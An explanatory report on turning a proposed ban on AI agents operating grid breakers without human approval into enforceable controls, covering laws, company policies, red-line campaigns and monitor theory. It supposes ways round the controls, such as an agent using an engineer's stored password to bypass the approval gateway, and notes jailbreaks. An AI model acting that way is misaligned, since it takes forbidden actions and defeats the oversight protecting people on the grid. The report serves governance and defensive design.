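# Deciding AI Rules and Enforcing Them: The Case of a Ban on Autonomous Control of Critical Infrastructure

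## What is the difference between deciding an AI rule and making it enforceable?

Governments and companies forbid some uses of artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union's AI Act bans public social scoring, for example, and AI companies publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with their models. Deciding what to forbid is a matter of values and politics, while building the technical means to hold people and machines to that decision is mostly a matter of engineering. Different people usually do these two jobs, and each job limits what the other can achieve. Lawmakers can write a ban that nobody knows how to enforce, and even a perfectly enforced ban can do harm.

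A rule is a statement in a law, treaty, contract or company policy that forbids certain uses or behaviours of AI. A red line is a rule that its makers mean to hold without exception, usually because a breach could do severe or irreversible harm. An enforcement mechanism is a technical means of preventing, detecting or stopping a breach, such as a filter, lock or alarm. A fine also enforces rules in the everyday sense, but here it counts as a consequence of a breach.

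Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport and finance. Much of it runs on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, for example by running code or sending commands, with little or no human direction at each step. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes answers, an agent connected to an OT network can act on its answers.

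### An agent and a breaker

An electricity distributor, which carries power over local lines to homes and businesses, might run an AI agent in its control room. The agent reads sensors for voltage and load. When a line fails or overloads, it drafts a switching plan, an ordered list of breakers to open and close so that power flows another way. Breakers are heavy switches that connect or disconnect sections of the network. The agent also has a connection through which it could send the switching commands itself. The distributor works under a rule that no AI system may change the grid's state unless a named person has approved that change.

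Researchers have already built cautious and more autonomous versions of this agent. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026), a language model drafts switching plans for when a safety shutoff has taken lines out of service. Each plan is a structured list of actions that software can check before anyone carries it out, and the researchers intend the model to assist human operators. The agent in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) makes changes itself, though only on simulated networks. It looks for faults such as a line loaded above 100% of its capacity, switches lines or adjusts generators, then reruns the simulation and repeats. In one run it disconnected a line, found the voltage too high at two points and then turned down the generators. On a live grid, the example rule would allow the first agent to draft plans but forbid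 the second agent's loop unless a person approved each change.

The rule draws on a proposal from a closed-door meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed AI red lines. The proposal would let AI recommend actions on critical infrastructure but "never execute them without human intervention". The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which summarises the meeting, reports that the proposal drew notable support but not full consensus. Also in December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries gave infrastructure operators similar but softer, voluntary advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

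### Questions of value and questions of engineering

Engineers cannot settle whether the rule is worth having, whom it should bind, or what exceptions it should allow. Approvals take time and staff, and some participants in London pointed out that a country which is slow to bring AI into its infrastructure can suffer serious economic and social harm. Someone has to decide whether the added safety justifies the delay and extra work. They must also decide whether the rule binds only the national grid operator or also a village water cooperative with one part-time technician. Exceptions require a similar judgment. Suppose a storm has emptied the control room and a broken line is sparking beside a forest. No measurement can settle whether the agent may open the breaker, because whoever decides must weigh the fire against the danger that an agent, or an attacker who has taken control of it, will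 one day exploit the exception.

Even after legislators have answered these questions, engineers still need to know what counts as a breach, who can detect one, and how to stop the command. For example, protective relays automatically open a breaker when the current exceeds a set threshold. An agent that alters the threshold doesn't operate a breaker directly, but it changes which breaker will open later, so the definition of a breach has to address such changes. Detection is also divided. The company that hosts the model sees text going in and out, the distributor sees commands on its own network, and the regulator sees neither unless somebody reports it. Finally, the command has to be blocked at a point it cannot avoid.

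Deciding a rule and making it enforceable overlap, because even a seemingly clerical choice of definition decides policy. The broad definition of AI used by CISA and its partners includes even ladder logic, the simple step-by-step programming of industrial controllers, and some automatic safety systems, but they aim their guidance at machine learning, language models and agents. If the breaker rule adopted the broad definition without that narrowing, it would outlaw protective automation that keeps the grid safe by opening breakers with no person involved.

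Enforceability also influences which rules are chosen, because some aims are easier to turn into technical controls than others. According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), approval gates, logging and narrowly limited permissions translate relatively well into such controls, while fairness and proportionality require judgement in context. The breaker rule is an approval gate, so it is unusually easy to implement. A requirement that AI manage the grid "proportionately" would be much harder for engineers to implement.

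Even here, the enforceable wording covers only part of the rule's aim. When the London participants discussed military systems, they worried that nobody can easily verify whether a human overseer reviews a machine's proposal or just rubber-stamps it. The distributor's log can show which engineer approved a plan and when, but not whether she read it.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* proposes three properties for a good red line: clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. Engineers need clarity to enforce a rule, meaning that the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable. Only political agreement can supply obvious unacceptability and universality (the same line in every place and period). The breaker rule does well on clarity but is weaker on universality, since approvals would be harder to provide in a country with few trained grid engineers than in one with many.

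### Technical AI governance

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) calls the engineering half technical AI governance and defines it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". Governance here means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Work that only makes a system perform better or more safely falls outside the definition. At the distributor, a gateway that checks each command for an approval would qualify because it lets somebody hold the agent to a rule, but training the agent to draft better switching plans would not.

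Reuel and her co-authors distinguish three functions, and each has a counterpart on the grid:

- Technical work can identify where somebody needs to act. Once researchers have shown a language model switching lines in simulation, a regulator knows that the matter of approval has stopped being hypothetical.
- It can inform the choice between options. Before choosing between a total ban on agents in control networks and a duty to obtain approval, the regulator could give engineers a set of faulty switching plans in a simulator and count how many they approve. If they wave most of them through, approval buys little safety.
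- It can enhance the options by making enforcement possible. If breaker controllers can check a digital signature, a legislator can demand a signed approval for each command; without such controllers the demand would be empty.

Reuel and colleagues warn against "techno-solutionism", which means relying on technical fixes alone for problems that are partly about values. Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems, and some of the tools can be used for bad purposes as easily as for good ones. A gateway that ties every approval to a named engineer would also let the distributor's managers watch their staff minute by minute.

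### Four steps from rule to consequence

Four steps lead from the decision to its effect. The middle two depend on a specification and a mechanism. A specification is a rule rewritten precisely enough for a program or a tester to tell whether a given event breaks it. Someone then builds the mechanism to match the specification.

| Step | Who mainly does the work | The breaker case | One way it can go wrong |
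|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Legislators, regulators or a company's management | No AI system may change the grid's state without a named person's approval of that change | The rule forbids too much, or the wrong thing |
| Specification | Regulators and engineers together | Each breaker command from the agent's account must match an approval, less than ten minutes old, in which an engineer on duty named that breaker and that operation | The agent alters a relay's threshold, which the text does not mention |
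| Mechanism | The distributor and its suppliers | A gateway between the agent and the control network drops any command without a matching approval | A maintenance connection leads around the gateway |
| Evidence and consequence | The distributor, auditors, the regulator, courts | Logs of commands and approvals; a fine, or loss of the agent's access | The agent works under an engineer's login, and the log names the engineer |

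The specification in the table is one of many possible versions. Ten minutes is an arbitrary figure, and whoever chooses it has to defend it to engineers who find it too short in a storm and to safety officials who find it too long. Mistakes in one row also carry into the rows below, since even a perfect gateway cannot enforce a relay threshold that the specification left out. The failure in the last row is common enough in ordinary computing that CISA and its partners ask operators to log an AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines.

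Engineers use a similar sequence for the systems they build. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has separate research areas for defining a system's purpose, building the system, and verifying that it works as specified. A prohibition also needs somebody with the authority to issue it first, and finally somebody with the power to impose consequences for breaking it.

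Enforcement mechanisms can prevent a breach, detect it or respond to it. Prevention happens before the breach, when the gateway drops an unapproved command so that the breaker never moves. Detection happens during or after the breach, for example when a program compares every breaker movement with the list of approvals and raises an alarm if one has no match. In the response, an operator or an automatic cut-off removes the agent's access and staff go back to manual switching.

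How much a rule should rely on prevention and how much on response depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. An engineer can reclose a wrongly opened breaker within minutes, so quick detection may be enough there. If the agent closes a breaker onto a line where a repair crew is working, no response helps. CISA and its partners also favour prevention because trouble caused by an AI system in direct control can escalate before operators notice it. Yet they call incidents inevitable and tell operators to plan for them.

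Responding to a violation can itself cause harm. Reuel and colleagues adopt a list of five corrections for an AI system already in service: restricting who may use it, how often, which features they get, or for which purposes, or shutting the model down. A sudden shutdown can disrupt everyone who depends on the model. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose their manual skills, so a distributor might discover during a storm that its staff can no longer work without the model.

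### How either half fails alone

A rule can fail to achieve its purpose even when everyone follows it. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China and defined the restricted chips by technical specifications. Nvidia's A800 chip complied with the rule. According to an assessment that Reuel and colleagues quote, it could still perform complex AI tasks, and it was a top seller in China until the US government updated the controls in October 2023.

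On the grid, a badly drawn rule could cause harm even if it were perfectly enforced. If the ban covered every automatic device, including protective relays, and the distributor enforced it flawlessly, a relay that sensed a dangerous current would have to wait for an engineer's approval while the line burned. Even McCann (2026), an advocate of the strictest enforcement, concedes the general point in *The Two Boundaries*. He argues for building enforcement into the structure of software so that every action passes a check. He claims mathematical certainty for the enforcement alone, and acknowledges that a system with a bad policy "faithfully executes the bad policy".

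The opposite failure is a sound rule that nobody can enforce. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act includes duties that depend on people being able to detect AI-generated media. Few would object to the aim, but Reuel and colleagues called such stipulations "currently unrealizable" with the detection tools of the time. Better tools may have made that judgement out of date, but the general problem has persisted. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, under a domestic regulator, an international coordinator, a marketplace that routes AI traffic, and industry self-regulation. Under all four arrangements, the main obstacle is that the missing mechanisms are overwhelmingly ones that nobody has finished building.

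A small electricity distributor could face this problem even if solving it required no new science. If its old breaker controllers obey any device on the network, it can't check whether a command was approved until it replaces them or installs something in front of them to do the check. The London participants feared that red lines without technical verification would become "purely symbolic". The same concern explains why the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal launched in September 2025, asks governments for "robust enforcement mechanisms" as well as an agreement.

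### Forbidding a use and forbidding a behaviour

Some AI rules limit how people use a system, and others limit what the system itself may do. A ban on AI-based mass surveillance is a rule about use, because it forbids people to deploy software for that purpose even if the software is capable of it. A rule about behaviour applies even when a user asks the system to break it. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings among AI scientists, proposed a rule of this second kind. Under it, an AI system could replicate or upgrade itself only if people expressly approved the step and helped with it.

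The breaker rule can prohibit either a use or a behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the AI policy site of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), lists running critical infrastructure without human oversight among the forbidden uses. A ban on that use puts the duty on the distributor, which breaks the rule as soon as it lets the agent run unattended, even if the agent never sends a command. The rule "No AI system may change the grid's state" prohibits a behaviour, so the first unapproved command breaks it, even if the distributor's own manager told the agent to send that command.

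The same incident can break one form of the rule without breaking the other. Suppose the distributor installs a sound gateway, but the agent finds an engineer's stored password and reaches the breaker through her account. The distributor has arguably kept a rule about use, even though the agent's behaviour is what the ban was meant to prevent. A regulator with only a rule about use would have to argue that the distributor was careless in setting up the gateway.

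Rules about use usually rest on penalties after the event, as World Economic Forum contributors observe, while rules about behaviour can also require safeguards in the design. The OECD post goes further on behaviour, proposing that policymakers and experts draw the boundary and developers prove in advance that their systems stay inside it. For systems based on large language models, the post says that today "probably they cannot", since nobody can trace such a model's decisions well enough and users keep finding prompts that defeat its safeguards. This is a serious objection to any rule that depends on the model behaving well, but a weaker one to the breaker rule, provided that every route to the breaker runs through a gateway outside the model. The distributor then has to prove something about the gateway, a much simpler piece of software, and need not establish what the agent might try.

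## Which uses of AI in critical infrastructure are prohibited today?

None of the main AI rules with legal force in late 2026 prohibits an electricity distributor from letting an AI agent operate its breakers unattended. Electricity law may still restrict this, for instance by requiring qualified staff in the control room. The bans on AI in critical infrastructure that people cite usually forbid attacks on infrastructure. The few texts that would forbid unattended operation are proposals, a state bill that had not become law by the end of 2025, and one company's terms of use.

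The relevant texts include the European Union's AI Act and three documents written by campaigners and scientists: the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the IDAIS statement, and the report on the London meeting, which The Future Society published. In 2025, Montana passed the Right to Compute Act and California's legislature took up Senate Bill 833. The AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI publish usage policies, and Anthropic also publishes a constitution that sets out how its model Claude should behave. Both companies rewrite these documents whenever they choose, so the date of a version matters.

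| Text | Date | What it forbids or requires | Binding force | Means of enforcement named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement | March 2024 | No AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | None (scientists' appeal) | Registration of powerful models, audits of national rules, proof of safety from developers |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; infrastructure duties start on 2 December 2027 | People must be able to oversee AI that serves as a safety component of certain infrastructure | Law in every member state | Assessment before sale, national supervisors, fines |
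| Montana's Right to Compute Act | 2025 | Anyone who deploys AI that controls critical infrastructure needs a risk management policy | State law | The written policy itself |
| California's Senate Bill 833 | Introduced in 2025 | At infrastructure under state agencies, a person would approve each action an AI system proposes | None (not law by the end of 2025) | Live human monitoring and a yearly assessment |
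| Anthropic's usage policy | Version of September 2025 | No use of its models to disrupt critical infrastructure or break into it | Contract with customers | Loss of access |
| *Global Call* | September 2025 | As an example only: no "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure" | None (public appeal) | A treaty, national licences and audits, an international verification body |
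| OpenAI's usage policies | Version of October 2025 | No automation of high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure | Contract with customers | Loss of access |
| The Future Society's report | Session of December 2025 | No "direct access to or executive control over" critical infrastructure for advanced models, which may only recommend actions | None (ideas from a discussion) | Monitoring of models' written reasoning, lists of software components |
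| Claude's constitution | January 2026 | Claude must never attack critical infrastructure or help anyone else to do so | The company's own commitment | Mainly training |

### Attacking a grid and running one

Suppose the distributor lets its agent reroute power all night with nobody watching, and the agent makes no mistakes. The distributor has crossed the line that the London participants discussed and, if the agent runs on an OpenAI model, has probably broken OpenAI's policy too. But it has done nothing that Anthropic's infrastructure clauses, the IDAIS statement or the *Global Call*'s example would forbid, because nobody attacked anything. If a criminal instead used an agent to break into the same control network and black out the town, Anthropic's clauses would clearly forbid it, and the harm would be the kind that the two appeals aim to prevent.

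A ban on attacks is easier to agree on because it harms no legitimate business and breaking into a control network is already a crime in most countries, whereas a ban on unattended operation restricts what lawful owners do with their own equipment.

Even the bans on attacks differ. IDAIS wants no AI system to be *able* to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own, so having the ability would breach the ban even if the system never attacked anything. The *Global Call*'s example concerns the uncontrolled release of such an agent. If a distributor's security team kept an attack agent in a locked laboratory to test its own defences, it would breach the IDAIS wording, but not the *Global Call*'s as long as the agent stayed under control. The *Global Call*'s example covers, "at minimum", mass social engineering that novices could carry out to steal credentials, complete autonomous attacks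 on hardened infrastructure, and the discovery of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

Bans on unattended operation differ in how much they require of a human. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that gives its authors' views and not the OECD's, objects to running infrastructure "without human oversight". An engineer who watches a screen and can press a stop button arguably provides oversight, even if the agent throws fifty switches before she reacts. OpenAI asks for "review", and a person can review a decision the next morning. The London proposal requires "human intervention" before the AI system executes anything, which is closer to the breaker rule, although an engineer could claim to have intervened by switching the agent on. Senate Bill 833 is the closest, since a person would have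 to approve each proposed action before the system carried it out.

The Future Society's report is not consistent on this point either. The first line of its infrastructure section forbids direct access. Read literally, that could stop an agent from reading a voltage sensor, although the same line lets AI recommend actions, which presumably requires access to some data. The next line asks only for sector-specific rules that "strictly limit or prohibit" autonomous control in finance, energy and water. The section on cyberattacks would keep frontier models, the most advanced ones, away from sensitive infrastructure unless they have passed rigorous security audits. These differences probably reflect separate discussion groups. A legislator who borrowed from the report would still have to choose between a prohibition and an audit requirement.

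### What came of the Global Call's deadline

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed the *Global Call*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society manage. The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines and have them working, with enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers don't endorse any particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They report that the same six dangers came up in every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Autonomous control of infrastructure is not on that list. The idea had support at the London meeting, which was one of the workshops, but it did not become a common demand of the campaign.

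The organisers' timetable was more modest than their headline. They hoped that states would endorse some first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that by December either the UN General Assembly would adopt a resolution inviting negotiations or ministers would issue a statement launching them. Either step would only have started talks on a treaty, which states would still have had to agree on and enforce.

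In early September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking states to agree on international red lines for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Two weeks later the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, which proposes no forbidden use and does not mention infrastructure. The 22 leaders who signed at the launch want mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The text is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France had not signed it, according to *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* in the Hindustan Times. The day after the launch, President Trump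 told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) in the Global Times.

In November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and AI companies together to sign a Paris Call for AI safety. Developers promised to publish the known risks of their systems, admit independent evaluators, strengthen internal supervision and build ways to interrupt their models, according to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026). Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. These commitments could help enforce a ban on autonomous control, but none of them is such a ban. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft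 and Mistral signed, and that CeSIA complained the text is too weak.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons suggest how long the next stage can take. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted states to start negotiating an agreement by the end of 2026. On 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, states agreed only to work on a possible accord for two more years, without committing to binding limits. Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complained to reporters that the talks were in their fourteenth year, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The weapons debate has a forum and a defined subject, while control of civilian infrastructure is not among the campaign's six recurring dangers.

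Two days later Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by asking states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Xinhua, in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), reports that he also wanted independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The summit produced a political appeal but no agreement. Berliner Zeitung, in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. With five weeks of 2026 left, Guterres was asking for a framework by late 2027, and the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

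### High-risk, but allowed: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out its outright bans in Article 5. They cover practices such as subliminal manipulation, public social scoring and some uses of biometric identification, but not the operation of infrastructure. Infrastructure appears in Annex III, a list of uses the Act permits under conditions.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that a system can qualify as high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws already cover, or because its maker intends it for one of the eight areas in Annex III. One of those areas is critical infrastructure, which includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of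 water, gas, heating or electricity.

It is debatable whether the distributor's agent is a safety component. The Act's definition covers components whose failure endangers people or property, and an agent that can energise a line under a repair crew seems to qualify. But the examples in the Act's preamble are protective devices, such as systems that monitor water pressure, and the preamble describes safety components as things infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. The distributor could argue that its agent runs the network rather than protecting it. If the agent only drafts switching plans, the distributor might also invoke an exemption for systems that do preparatory work. So Annex III may not cover every agent in a control room.

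A high-risk classification still wouldn't impose the breaker rule. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, but it doesn't require a person to approve each action at a power company. Legislators did require human confirmation for one use, remote biometric identification, where at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

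These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, they will now apply to Annex III systems, including those for infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. After that, a company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, with the higher limit applying to large firms.

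Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the rules will fit agents even then. They argue that the Act's drafters assumed that a system would have clear limits when it goes into service, that its risks would stay fairly stable, and that responsibility would be clearly divided among the companies involved. A distributor could buy an agent that only drafts plans and connect it to the breakers a year later. Its maker would have assessed a much less dangerous system, and the two companies could then dispute which of them had to give the regulator a new assessment.

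### Company policies and state laws

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids customers to use its models to disrupt or destroy systems such as power grids and water treatment plants, or to gain unauthorised access to critical systems. The distributor has authorised its own agent, so the ban on unauthorised access doesn't cover it. The policy also requires human review in some high-risk uses, including legal, medical and financial ones, but power and water aren't on the list. The constitution's hard constraint on infrastructure is similar in scope and forbids Claude to attack power grids, water systems or financial systems, whoever asks. This constraint applies even where a customer has agreed to no terms, but its effectiveness depends on how well Anthropic has trained the model to follow it.

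OpenAI's October 2025 policies bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions in critical infrastructure, among other areas, without human review. Of the three company texts, only this one applies to a well-meaning utility. It leaves customers to judge which decisions are high-stakes, and an electricity distributor might reasonably think that a routine switching operation isn't.

Company policies have contractual force, but the parties can bargain over them. The organisers of the *Global Call* recount that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a US military contract worth $200 million. A less determined supplier might have agreed to drop them, and no legislature would have had a say.

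Montana's Right to Compute Act permits AI control of critical infrastructure. It mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing resources from state restrictions. If an AI system controls all or part of a critical facility, the deployer must develop a risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards. A Montana electricity distributor could therefore let an AI agent switch breakers on its own, provided that the distributor's policy addressed the risk sensibly.

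California's Senate Bill 833, from State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have imposed nearly the same requirement as the breaker rule. State agencies in charge of critical infrastructure would have needed a person to monitor the AI system in real time and approve its plans and actions before execution. The bill hadn't become law by the end of 2025, and it would have applied to state agencies but not to the privately owned distributors that supply most of California's electricity. The Texas, New York and California measures that the OECD site's post lists as emerging red lines cover other matters, such as the manipulation of children and unlawful deepfakes. Legislators are also pursuing bills on the power to shut down AI systems, which is a separate question from who approves a command.

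### Is the stricter rule worth having?

Supporters of a ban on autonomous control point to the way failures spread through infrastructure. When a power line trips, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip in turn. The London participants feared that a single error could spread in this way through a whole finance, energy or water system. In the blackout of August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, most of the collapse took place within minutes. An engineer who learns of a bad command only after an AI agent has sent it may have no chance to reverse it.

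That blackout also shows the weakness of relying on people. An alarm system had failed at an Ohio utility, and its operators, though fully in control, did not realise how many lines they were losing in the hour before the collapse. An agent with permission to disconnect some customers quickly might have contained the failure, although it might equally have acted on the same faulty data. An approval rule helps only when the approver has time to think and information at least as good as the machine's. During a fast cascade the approver has neither, which is why grids already leave the fastest decisions to protective relays.

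The London participants' second worry was jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. A successful jailbreak in a control room could let an outsider covertly control the grid. That danger alone doesn't justify requiring human approval, because software outside the model could also refuse dangerous commands, and attackers deceive people too. Human approval adds most where the danger depends on something the software can't detect, such as a repair crew that has gone back to a line after reporting it clear.

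There is also evidence that agents fail unpredictably. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. It found suitable products and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked. Later versions with better oversight tools did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. An office shop whose customers push for discounts is a poor model of a substation, and newer agents are more capable. Still, the different results at the two offices suggest that distributors should be cautious about relying on successful trials elsewhere.

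Opponents of a strict ban point to the harm from slow adoption. The London participants did not quantify this harm and treated it mainly as a reason why governments might resist a ban, which doesn't show that a ban would be a mistake. The wish for faster adoption is widespread. At the Bridgetown summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded that AI sometimes moves faster than safety but also wanted it to spread more quickly in the global South, according to Berliner Zeitung. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, the signatories say they aim to lay foundations for "safe adoption". Slow adoption can lead to deaths as well as financial losses, for example if a hospital waits longer for power after a storm because an engineer has forty switching plans to approve.

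Much of this disagreement concerns which actions a rule should cover. A few minutes' delay is usually acceptable for an operation that can kill someone or that nobody can reverse. For a routine adjustment that the agent makes hundreds of times a day, approval is a greater burden and probably achieves less, because a tired engineer stops looking closely. The breaker rule requires a person to approve every change of state, whatever the risk. Its simplicity makes it harder to evade, but engineers also have to give attention to changes that hardly matter.

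## How does a ban written in words become a test a machine can apply?

A legislator can vote on the breaker rule as written, but a program can't apply it. A program at the distributor has to allow or refuse each message sent to a device. Before engineers can write it, someone has to decide when an agent is acting without approval ("autonomously", in most proposals), which messages change the state of anything, and which equipment counts as critical infrastructure.

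Some rules are hard to define this way. The World Economic Forum contributors who want red lines to be measurable concede that a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is one of them, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The breaker rule is easier to define because control equipment accepts a limited set of commands. Even so, each of its three terms can be read so broadly that the rule bans harmless acts, or so narrowly that it allows dangerous ones. Suppose a regulator's drafting team works through the terms with the distributor's engineers.

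### "Autonomous"

Under a broad definition, the agent acts autonomously whenever it sends a command that nobody approved individually just before it went out. After a storm, an engineer might check a plan of twelve switching steps against the network diagram and approve it. A ban using this definition would wrongly require the agent to stop before every step so that she could approve it again.

Under a narrow definition, the agent might count as autonomous only if no person had authorised it to work on the network at all. Suppose a manager tells the agent on Monday to keep voltages within limits, and on Thursday night it opens a breaker that nobody had thought about. The distributor could then point to Monday's instruction as the approval.

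The team could let an engineer approve a whole plan, provided that the approval lists each breaker, each operation and their order. The engineer would have to be on duty and sign with something the agent can't use, such as a physical key. Her signature would have to cover the commands themselves, because the agent's summary of them may be inaccurate. Approvals can also become outdated. If a protective relay disconnects a nearby line three minutes after she signs, the plan may overload another line.

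### "Change the state"

A narrow definition that covers only commands to open or close a breaker misses relay thresholds and set points. Set points are target values for automatic equipment, such as the voltage that many transformers adjust themselves to maintain.

A broad definition covers any output that alters the flow of power. Read literally, it includes a text message telling customers that their supply will return at six, if they respond by switching on their ovens.

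Price signals fall between the two. The agent might lower the overnight price for charging cars. If customers read the price and decide for themselves, the signal resembles the text message. If 20,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each start automatically when the price drops, one signal adds 140 megawatts of demand. The team could therefore have the test cover any signal that equipment responds to without a human decision, if the response is above a certain size.

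### "Critical infrastructure"

A regulator can publish a list of substations and control centres, or it can set a threshold of effect, such as any equipment whose failure could cut power to 1,000 people. The threshold is broader and sometimes gives silly results. For example, an agent that manages the electrics of an apartment block with 1,000 residents would need an engineer's approval to reset the building's main switch. The list is narrower and goes out of date, since repairs can leave an unlisted substation as the only supply to a hospital.

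A list is also easier for a machine to apply than a threshold. A gateway can look up a device almost instantly, but applying a threshold requires a forecast of who would lose power, which changes with the season and the position of every other switch. One compromise is to generate the list from the threshold and regenerate it whenever the network changes.

### The specification

The team's choices would produce something like this:

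1. The rule covers every device on the regulator's list. Engineers rebuild the list from a model of the network each week and after any major repair.
2. A change of state is any command, set point, settings file or program that an AI system's account sends to a listed device. It is also any signal to which customers' equipment responds automatically, once such signals have moved more than 5 megawatts within an hour.
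3. An approval is a record signed by an engineer on duty, naming the device, the operation or value, and its place in the plan. For a signal to customers, it names the largest change in demand allowed.
4. An approval lapses once the agent has used it, after ten minutes, or when a nearby breaker moves in a way the plan did not foresee.
5. Any change of state without a live, matching approval is a breach.

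A twelve-step plan may well take longer than ten minutes, so the team would have to lengthen the limit for long plans or ask the engineer to renew her approval midway.

### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gave the first formal model of monitors that could enforce such a text. It considers mechanisms that observe a system's steps as it runs and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls are one example. Another is the reference monitor, a component that every action must pass through and that allows or refuses each one. The distributor's gateway is a reference monitor.

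Such a monitor can observe only what the system has done so far, not what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derives three conditions that a rule must meet for such a monitor to enforce it. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, since the monitor observes only one. A breach must remain a breach whatever happens next, because the system might stop before it repairs the damage. And every breach must be detectable after a finite number of steps, or there would be no point at which the monitor could act.

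Rules that meet all three are called safety properties. The term is a technical one, and it covers any rule that some definite bad event must never happen, dangerous or not. In symbols, write σ for a run, meaning a finite or infinite sequence of events, and P(σ) for "σ keeps the rule". The rule is a safety property if, for every run σ,

¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃σ′ ≼ σ (σ′ finite) such that ∀τ ≽ σ′: ¬P(τ)

Here ¬ means "not", and σ′ ≼ σ means that σ′ is a beginning of σ. If a run breaks the rule, some finite beginning of it already does, and so does every run with that beginning. If the agent's fortieth message opens a breaker without approval, the first forty messages are σ′, and an approval that arrives with the forty-first doesn't undo the breach.

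A monitor can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor can stop a program, but it can't stop time from passing. For the same reason, it can't enforce a requirement that an engineer review each of the agent's commands within 24 hours. The gateway can lock the agent out when the time is up, but by then the breach has happened. The ten-minute limit in the specification avoids this problem because a permission expires when the ten minutes end, which doesn't break the rule.

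Ligatti, Bauer and Walker show in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005) exactly which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only pass an action or halt the system. The rule must be a safety property, it must permit a run in which nothing happens, and a program must be able to decide, for any finite run, whether it keeps the rule. The second condition matters when legislators write exceptions. If they required the agent to open a breaker beside a fire, doing nothing would break the rule, and the monitor could not enforce that duty by blocking actions.

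Schneider describes the monitors themselves as security automata, machines with a set of states and rules for moving between them. One of his examples has two states and forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The same construction works for "no breaker command without prior approval". For one operation on one breaker, it looks like this:

```
                    approval recorded
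   NO APPROVAL  ------------------------->  APPROVED
                <-------------------------
                 command sent, or approval
                          lapses
```

The automaton starts in the left-hand state. An event with no arrow from the current state leaves the automaton where it is, except that the gateway refuses the command if the agent sends it while the automaton is in the left-hand state. Several automata can run side by side and together enforce all their rules, so a distributor with 300 breakers could run 600 copies, one for opening and one for closing each breaker.

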